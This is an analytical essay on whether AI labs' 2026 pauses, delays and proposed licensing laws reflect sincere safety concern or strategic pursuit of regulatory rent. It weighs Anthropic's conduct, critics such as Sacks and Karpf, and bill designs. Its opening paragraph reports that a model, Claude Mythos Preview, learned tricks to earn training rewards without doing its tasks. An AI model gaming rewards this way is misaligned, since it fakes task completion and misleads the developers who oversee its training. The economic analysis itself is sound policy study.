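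Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also disclosed some earlier sacrifices. In February the company threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to learn tricks for earning rewards without doing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new features until teams met strict targets. The company took these steps before any incident forced it to, and lost time and sales by doing so. But a careful strategic lab might have done all of this too, because a model that cheats on its training tasks is a worse product, and a company can lose its most valuable asset if somebody steals its models.

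Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Verification matters for judging motives as well as for safety. Outsiders learned what the labs had stopped, and for how long, mostly from the labs themselves, so they had little way to estimate what the halts had cost.

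### A slowdown that costs no commercial advantage

In his September essay, Amodei set out three steps. First, frontier labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately and unilaterally. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law makes it hard for competitors to agree. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

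He also wrote that coordinated pacing would provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. This is a sensible argument for coordination, because labs are more likely to accept a slowdown that lets them keep their position. But if a lab can support the plan without losing commercial advantage, a strategic lab can support it too, so support doesn't signal sincerity. The leader, which Anthropic was at the time, may even gain.

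Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, and described their new position as safety over growth, even at a cost. But none of them had to give anything up to endorse it. Unless all four are sincere, at least one strategic lab endorsed it too, so an endorsement can't distinguish sincere labs from strategic ones. It would have been more informative if a lab had refused.

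The promise to let in outside evaluators was harder to fake. Keeping it costs little money, but a lab that hides problems has more to lose from letting outsiders in than a lab that doesn't. Amodei reported that evaluators had started work by November. How much this shows about the lab's sincerity depends on whether the evaluators are independent, and there are serious doubts about that.

### The delay in November

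Anthropic's delay, announced on November 30, is a better test of motives than the summer halts because Amodei did not attribute it to any incident. Nolan had quoted a well-known AI commentator who hoped that labs would slow down proactively next time, and Anthropic appeared to be doing so. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January.

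Liability and fear of another incident explain this delay less well, though they still play some part, since Anthropic said its safeguards for the next model weren't ready. A profit-seeking lab had other reasons to wait. Postponing a large training run frees scarce chips for paying customers, and businesses may prefer a supplier that seems careful. If a six-week delay cost close to $17 billion, the bottom of the range estimated earlier, customer trust and extra sales could make up for it even if no law followed.

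Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to help build stronger ones. This is a mild step, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Amodei's proposed law would require 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. Arco similarly took a cheap step alone but would take the expensive one only if California required every refiner to do the same. Both companies' behaviour fits either a company that wants economic rent or one that can't afford to be undercut.

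Amodei's position on the law itself is more revealing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules in most areas. He also insists that obeying the new law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company bargaining for a comfortable licence would want both protections, since a single national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty state rules and immunity from lawsuits could be worth billions. Amodei's statements don't bind him, but they run against his company's interest, so they deserve more weight than most. He does favour fault-based liability, which is easier on companies than strict liability, under which they pay for harm from a defective product however careful they were.

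### Sacks and the case for slowing down without asking for anything

The day after the September essay, David Sacks made the strongest attack on the labs' motives. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he told the labs to slow down on their own and ask for nothing in return. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, summarised his point as the labs not needing Washington's permission to slow down. If they believe their models are dangerous, they can stop training them tomorrow. Because they ask for an approval system instead, Sacks infers that they want the system.

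According to Kahn, Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only it can easily follow, and would profit because those rules would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. Sacks also expects models to wait in long queues for approval, and would rather discipline the labs through product liability. Liability would make labs pay for the harm they cause without giving anybody a licence, and the threat would apply equally to large and small companies. Constantin notes that strict liability rules covering AI start in Europe on December 9.

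Asking a lab to slow down and ask for nothing is a good test for catching strategic labs, because a lab that never asks for rules is less likely to bring them about by pausing, and so has less rent to expect. But many sincere labs would fail the test too. Suppose pausing alone would cost a lab 40 and produce safety it values at 20, because its rivals would carry on. A slowdown binding every lab would cost it 10 and produce safety it values at 100. That lab will refuse to pause alone and campaign hard for a rule. A strategic lab that expected a large rent would do the same, so a lab that asks for rules without first stopping has revealed very little about its motives.

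Anthropic then partly met Sacks's demand by delaying a model on its own in November, but it also asked for legislation. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reported that Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. His judgement seems to depend more on the request for legislation than on the pause. If many officials think as he does, a solo pause adds little to the chance of a law, so q is small and a strategic lab has less reason to pause. In that case, scepticism about pauses makes the ones that do happen somewhat more credible.

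Sacks also doubts the danger. He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Somebody who thinks the danger is small will naturally look for a commercial explanation of the warnings, which need no such explanation if the danger is large. So part of the disagreement about the labs' motives is a disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

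### How Amodei and Kahn reply

Amodei's main reply is that the rules Anthropic supports burden the largest labs. In his August post on X, quoted by Kahn, he wrote that many of these rules exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. The Responsible Scaling Policy similarly recommended in February, well before this dispute, that regulators try to spare smaller developers. A rule that exempts newcomers and slows the leaders is a poor tool for regulatory capture. How much rent would remain depends on what happens to a small company once it grows past the threshold.

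He also thinks AI concentrates economic power without help from regulators, because training and running strong models takes so much computing power. That weakens one version of the capture theory, because Anthropic gains less from a law that keeps others out if few companies can afford to compete with it anyway.

Amodei's second reply concerns his company's record. He wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is left with no choice by circumstances.

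The best evidence for Amodei's claim is a decision unrelated to pausing, Anthropic's refusal to give the military unrestricted lawful use of its models, which put far more than one contract at risk. Rent-seeking is a bad explanation for this refusal, since it antagonised the government that would have to grant any licence. Anthropic may still have gained from it, for example in staff loyalty. Semafor reported that a leaked memo, in which Amodei attacked President Trump and OpenAI, had angered the administration and spurred officials to carry out their threat to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The leak made Anthropic's losses larger than it had planned for, so the total doesn't measure what it was willing to lose.

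Kahn accepts that larger companies find rules easier to follow, but denies that this makes safety regulation a racket. He repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's joke that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. People also generally want drivers to be licensed and cars to be roadworthy, and Kahn doesn't think regulation is the main reason a few companies dominate car manufacturing. He adds that some of China's AI laws, on data labelling and identifying AI-generated content, are already stricter than America's.

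Kahn's examples show that safety rules can coexist with plenty of competition, as long as nobody limits the number of permits and an ordinary business can afford to comply. Frontier AI would meet the first condition under Amodei's proposals but may not meet the second. A restaurant inspection costs little, whereas a new lab might need months of audits, and each month of delay hurts a company with one product more than it hurts Google. So Kahn's argument makes a very large rent less plausible without ruling out a moderate one. It also doesn't show why a lab wants the rules, since a cynical restaurant chain and a conscientious one could both support food inspections.

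### Karpf and the case against trusting sincere labs

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf doesn't extend the same trust to Sam Altman or Elon Musk. He thinks every one of the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, because the government would require other labs to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This is close to Denicolò's model, in which a firm with low compliance costs wants every firm to comply. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

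The February change to the Responsible Scaling Policy supports that prediction. Anthropic kept a demanding promise for more than two years, then replaced it when competition made it look expensive. The listing is weaker evidence, because a sincere lab that expected to need a long pause would also want to raise as much cash as it could first. A larger reserve raises A, the biggest loss the lab can survive. The $93.5 billion from the listing makes a costly pause easier to afford, but Anthropic may not use the money for one.

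Karpf is most persuasive on the evaluators. Anthropic compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but the law gives those supervisors their power. If outside evaluators earn as much as the lab's own staff, the money will probably come from people invested in the lab, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf thinks the result would look like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can withdraw any authority held over it by METR, the evaluation group Amodei named as an example. A strategic lab loses little by making a promise it can cancel at will.

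Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself fits the essays less well. The September essay already called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier labs, and the November one proposed a federal law. Karpf's broader point still holds, that even binding government rules may be wrong if their design comes from a company that will profit from them. He would rather existing agencies enforce the law more aggressively, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, on what that agency could do. On this view, the sincerity of a pause hardly matters, because even a sincere company shouldn't write the rules.

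### How far the acts of 2026 distinguish a sincere lab

For each of Anthropic's acts, the table gives rough guesses of how likely a sincere lab and a strategic lab in its position would have been to do the same. Dividing the first guess by the second gives the factor by which an observer should multiply the odds that Anthropic is sincere.

| What Anthropic did | Chance for a sincere lab | Chance for a strategic lab | Effect on the odds |
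|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew its promise to pause alone | 60% | 90% | × 0.67 |
| Offered in June to pause if others did | 90% | 80% | × 1.1 |
| Halted risky training after the incidents | 95% | 85% | × 1.1 |
| Let in outside evaluators | 60% | 50% | × 1.2 |
| Delayed its next model by six weeks | 45% | 30% | × 1.5 |

An observer who started with even odds would end at about three to two, or a 60 percent chance that Anthropic is sincere. The February change roughly cancels the combined effect of the June offer, the summer halts and the evaluators, leaving only the effect of the November delay. An observer who agreed with Sacks might think a strategic lab just as likely as a sincere one to delay its next model or let in evaluators, and would then end at about 46 percent. If a sincere lab was twice as likely as a strategic one to refuse the Pentagon's terms, the refusal would raise the 60 percent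 to 75 percent and shift the odds more than any of the five acts in the table.

These figures treat the acts as independent, which overstates their combined strength as evidence. Safety-minded employees might push even a strategic Anthropic into all of them, in which case five acts are not much better evidence than one. An observer would then learn that the company responds to its staff, but not how long that will last now that outside shareholders own part of it.

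OpenAI's record is even less informative about its sincerity, because its main act of restraint was a halt that almost any lab would have made after the Hugging Face breach. If a sincere lab was 95 percent likely to halt and a strategic one 85 percent, the halt would raise a 50 percent probability that OpenAI is sincere to only about 53 percent.

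## Rules and pledges that would leave a strategic lab little to gain

A government that introduces licensing also decides, at least partly, how much licence holders will profit from it. If it keeps those profits small, a strategic lab has little reason to pause, so even a pause that costs a lab fairly little is good evidence of sincerity.

In the second case of the earlier worked example, licensing was worth 200 and a strategic lab expected 60 from a pause, more than the 50 it could afford to lose. Suppose the law also taxed away three-quarters of the licensing rent. The lab would keep 50 and expect only 15 from a pause, so any pause costing between 15 and 35 would distinguish sincere labs from strategic ones. A strategic lab that made a pause costing 20 would expect to lose 5 instead of gaining 40. Any tax above a sixth would make some affordable pause convincing, though with a tax just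 above a sixth, the lab would have to lose nearly all it could afford.

The tax has to fall specifically on the rent. A higher tax on all profit reduces a lab's gains from licensing and its losses from pausing by the same proportion, so a pause that was profitable before the tax is still profitable after it. The lab also has to expect the tax when it decides whether to pause. Congress taxed the windfall from CFCs only after DuPont had announced its phase-out. If a lab thinks there is an even chance that lawmakers will drop the tax, its expected rent is 37.5 instead of 15.

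### Auctions, open licences and expiry dates

To tax a rent, officials must estimate what a company would have earned without the law, and the company has a strong incentive to mislead them. Auctioning a fixed number of licences avoids this problem, because each winner pays roughly what the highest losing bidder was willing to pay. A lab that values its licence at 200 and outbids a rival that values it at 150 keeps 50, the same as under the three-quarters tax.

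American regulators gave away many early mobile phone licences by lottery. The economist John McMillan recounted in 1994 that a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to Southwestern Bell for $41 million. The government later switched to auctions and collected much of that money itself. European governments auctioned third-generation mobile licences in 2000. According to the economist Paul Klemperer, Britain raised about €650 per person, the Netherlands €170 and Switzerland €20. Britain had many more bidders than licences. The Netherlands offered five licences in a market with five established operators, and Switzerland ended up with four bidders for four licences. An auction of five frontier AI licences among the five strongest labs would probably raise little, as Switzerland's did, and leave nearly all the rent with the winners.

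Auctions also favour companies with cash, and Anthropic has up to $250 billion. Britain dealt with this by reserving one licence for a newcomer. The United States let small companies pay for mobile licences in instalments, and the biggest winner, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion and went bankrupt. An auction needs a fixed number of licences, which creates much of the scarcity that makes them valuable. Auctions therefore make most sense if the danger grows with the number of labs, as it does in Gan's model.

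The government could license every firm that passes the same test. Profits from licensing would then come only from differences in the cost of passing. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue but 20 percent of the revenue of a company with sales of $500 million. The test also has to be public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised its framework for frontier models in August 2026 but declined to publish it. A newcomer can't prepare for a test it can't read, and officials applying a secret standard can favour whichever company they like.

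Lawmakers can set an expiry date for the rules without estimating the rent. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a steady rent that lasts three years is worth about a quarter of a permanent one, so a three-year limit reduces the rent's value about as much as the three-quarters tax. But incumbents will lobby for renewal. If lawmakers renew the rules four times out of five, the rent in the example is worth 125.

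Exempting small developers from the cost of licensing reduces the rent incumbents earn from it, because their likely challengers don't have to pay. A sharp threshold restores some of that rent, because a company whose sales grow past $500 million must pay the full $100 million and may prefer to sell itself to an incumbent.

A speed limit that binds only the leaders could make the rent negative, since customers could leave for companies not bound by it. But a challenger that caught up would also come under the limit, so it would struggle to pass the leaders.

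The table applies these rules to the worked example. The compliance advantage of 20 and the speed limit's cost of 30 are invented.

| Rule | Worth of licensing to the lab | Expected rent from a pause | Affordable pauses that prove sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing limits the rent | 200 | 60 | None |
| Tax of three-quarters on the rent | 50 | 15 | Cost of 15 to 35 |
| Auction, best losing bid of 150 | 50 | 15 | Cost of 15 to 35 |
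| Three-year limit, never renewed | 50 | 15 | Cost of 15 to 35 |
| Three-year limit, renewed four times in five | 125 | 37 | Cost of 37 to 50 |
| Licences for all who pass, leaving a compliance advantage | 20 | 6 | Cost of 6 to 26 |
| Speed limit on leaders only | −30 | −9 | Any cost up to 11 |

### What the current proposals would be worth to a leading lab

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, creates almost no rent because nobody needs permission to release a model. It only makes large developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei has written that it completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue, which slightly overstates the exemption. A company with little revenue still has some duties under SB 53 if it uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that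 a federal draft from June 2026 differed from the state laws by requiring a minimum revenue even for ordinary "frontier developers".

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested covering companies with about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The revenue floor is looser, at five times the earlier figure, but the computing threshold is stricter, at a tenth of SB 53's. Anthropic also wants to move to thresholds based on capability, because dangerous models will need less computing power over time. That makes sense for safety, but it could bring in small companies that the spending test now exempts.

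This framework imposes heavier duties than SB 53. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists a risk report every six months and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the system to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block a release.

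In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found it weaker than an existing bill, the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and bar state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

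This draft wouldn't do much to exclude competitors, since self-certified audits would be cheap for everyone. It would benefit Anthropic by protecting it from the government. In the earlier calculation, a one-in-five chance that a hostile administration would abuse its licensing power cut a rent of $170 billion to $76 billion. If a court's approval reduced that chance to one in twenty, the rent would be about $147 billion. A strategic lab would badly want a clause requiring that approval. So might a sincere lab that had just spent a year fighting the Department of War, and Hashim also traces the draft to the administration's treatment of Anthropic.

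Still, a bill that a company gives lawmakers privately is better evidence of what it wants than a public essay. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Six weeks later, Amodei's November outline left states free to go further in most areas.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the November outline covers only companies at or near the frontier. Parekh calls the power it gives the government to stop training runs close to a licence to train. Amodei had considered limiting the computing power labs use for capabilities research, but now prefers to block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. A limit on computing power would slow every leader. The rule Amodei prefers would do less to slow labs that are better at proving their models safe, and Anthropic presumably expects to be good at that.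 Denicolò's clean firm has the same advantage.

The FRONTIER Act, one of three bills Congress can choose from, has three tiers, with duties that grow with a developer's revenue and spending, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The top tier, for companies with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, covers roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a rule change couldn't remove small firms' exemption.

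*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the other two bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, though most of it would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, gives no size threshold for the SAFE AI Act. None of the three bills would stop states from passing stronger laws, and FRONTIER dropped its limits on state laws after July.

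| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Probable rent for a leading lab |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nobody | Close to zero |
| Anthropic's June framework | The government | Small, unless the tests keep out open-weight rivals |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court | Moderate, mostly protection from officials |
| Amodei's November outline | The government, including during training | Small or negative, depending on who passes the safety test |
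| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, for up to 90 days at a time | Probably negative for the top five |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator, by refusing approval | The largest of the three bills |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | Small or negative, as it limits growth |

The last column is a judgement based on the terms of each proposal. None of them caps the number of licences, so the $1.25 trillion case, in which a law removes two equal rivals, looks very unlikely. MONITOR would also add less rent than it first appears. Hashim and colleagues think it would largely formalise what the administration already does, and a law adds rent only by keeping out companies that the current system lets in.

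### Open-weight models and the critics' case

Open-weight models are the cheapest competition leading labs face, and much of the rent therefore depends on how a law treats them. Forkast reports that Amodei opposes banning them but wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Forkast concludes that this favours established companies. The developer Simon Willison quotes an open letter, signed by Amazon and later by OpenAI, which argues that relying on a few closed models "weakens competition".

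The same test can be harder for an open model to pass. A closed lab can filter requests, ban dangerous users and withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can strip out its safeguards and nobody can recall it. If the test takes safeguards into account, an open model will fail at a lower level of capability than a closed one. That may be the right result, because the open model is harder to control, but the closed labs would profit from it.

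The effect depends on whether the threshold moves with the frontier. If it does, open models that trail by several months stay exempt as long as they remain behind. A fixed capability threshold would cover them once they reached it, and the leading labs would then have the market above that level to themselves. A fixed threshold fits the danger better, since a model that can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when a stronger model appears. However, Amodei says that off-frontier models should face lighter tests, which suggests a moving threshold.

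Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with complex compliance rules.

The thresholds partly address this, because a ten-person start-up would almost never have $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion on research. Miller's stronger argument concerns the many small firms that build products on open-weight models trained by others. An exemption spares these firms the paperwork, but if the company that trains their model can't pass the test, they will have to buy from a lab that can.

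### What a lab could give up on its own

A lab can also shrink its rent without waiting for a law. It could ask lawmakers not to favour companies that have already trained a large model, or promise to go to the back of the queue for a licence. It could publish its testing and monitoring tools so that rivals could comply as cheaply, as Arco did when it offered competitors its gasoline formula for free. These steps have a drawback for a sincere lab that thinks the world is safer with a careful company in the lead.

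The most direct step would be for a lab to pledge away its gains from licensing. In the worked example, it could sign a binding contract to pay a charity 150 if licensing became law. That would leave it with a rent of 50, the same as under the tax, without anyone having to measure its profits. If the lab then paused at a cost of 20, a sceptic could see that a strategic lab would lose money by doing the same.

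The best-known proposal of this kind is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2020. A company would commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. In their illustrative schedule, the company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, and 20 to 50 percent on profits above that.

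The clause is meant to share out enormous wealth and would hardly affect a licensing rent. A tenth of a percent of world output is about $120 billion a year, whereas a rent with a present value of $360 billion comes to about $36 billion a year. No leading lab is known to have adopted the clause. OpenAI adopted a similar rule in 2019, capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promising the rest to its nonprofit parent, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. In its June framework on job losses, Anthropic offered to pay its "fair share" if AI companies made transformative profits, but the new taxes it discusses would start only if unemployment passed historic highs.

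Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That pledge works like a tax on all profit, because it reduces the founders' losses from pausing and their gains from licensing by the same proportion. It is evidence that they want something besides money, but it doesn't make a pause harder to fake. It also doesn't reduce the other shareholders' gains.

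### The drawbacks of a smaller rent

Shrinking the rent makes pauses more informative but also rarer and shorter. In the worked example, a sincere lab values the safety a pause provides at 20. With an expected rent of 60, it would make any pause it could afford, up to a cost of 50. With an expected rent of 15, it would make only pauses costing up to 35. A strategic lab would then make no pause costing more than 15, even though its pause might have reduced the danger as much as any other lab's.

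A sincere lab may also need the rent as security for a loan. This hardly matters for proving sincerity, because the lab can afford a pause costing 20 from its own resources. It does matter if the world needs a long pause that costs 70. Without the tax, investors might have financed most of that against an expected rent of 60. With the tax, the sincere lab wouldn't want such a pause even if it could borrow the money. So a government that mainly wants labs to stop may do better to leave them some of the rent and accept that it won't learn who is sincere.

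A tax on the rent would also leave in place the other rewards of pausing, such as easier recruiting. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates who joined Anthropic did so because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates cite such practices to look like a good fit, which would exaggerate the effect. Even so, a lab that spends heavily on researchers could gain a lot from a reputation for caution.

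If these rewards are worth 10 to a lab that pauses and the taxed rent is 15, a pause must cost more than 25 to rule out mimicry. If the rewards are worth 40, it must cost more than 55, and no affordable pause is convincing even though the tax has removed most of the rent. A government therefore can't make a pause informative just by taxing licensing profits if customers and staff reward caution generously.

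Some of this reward would shrink as more labs imitated sincere pauses, because researchers who join a lab for its principles will stop being impressed by pauses they think are advertising. But customers such as banks would keep rewarding strategic labs for pausing, because a careful supplier's product is more reliable whatever the supplier's motives.
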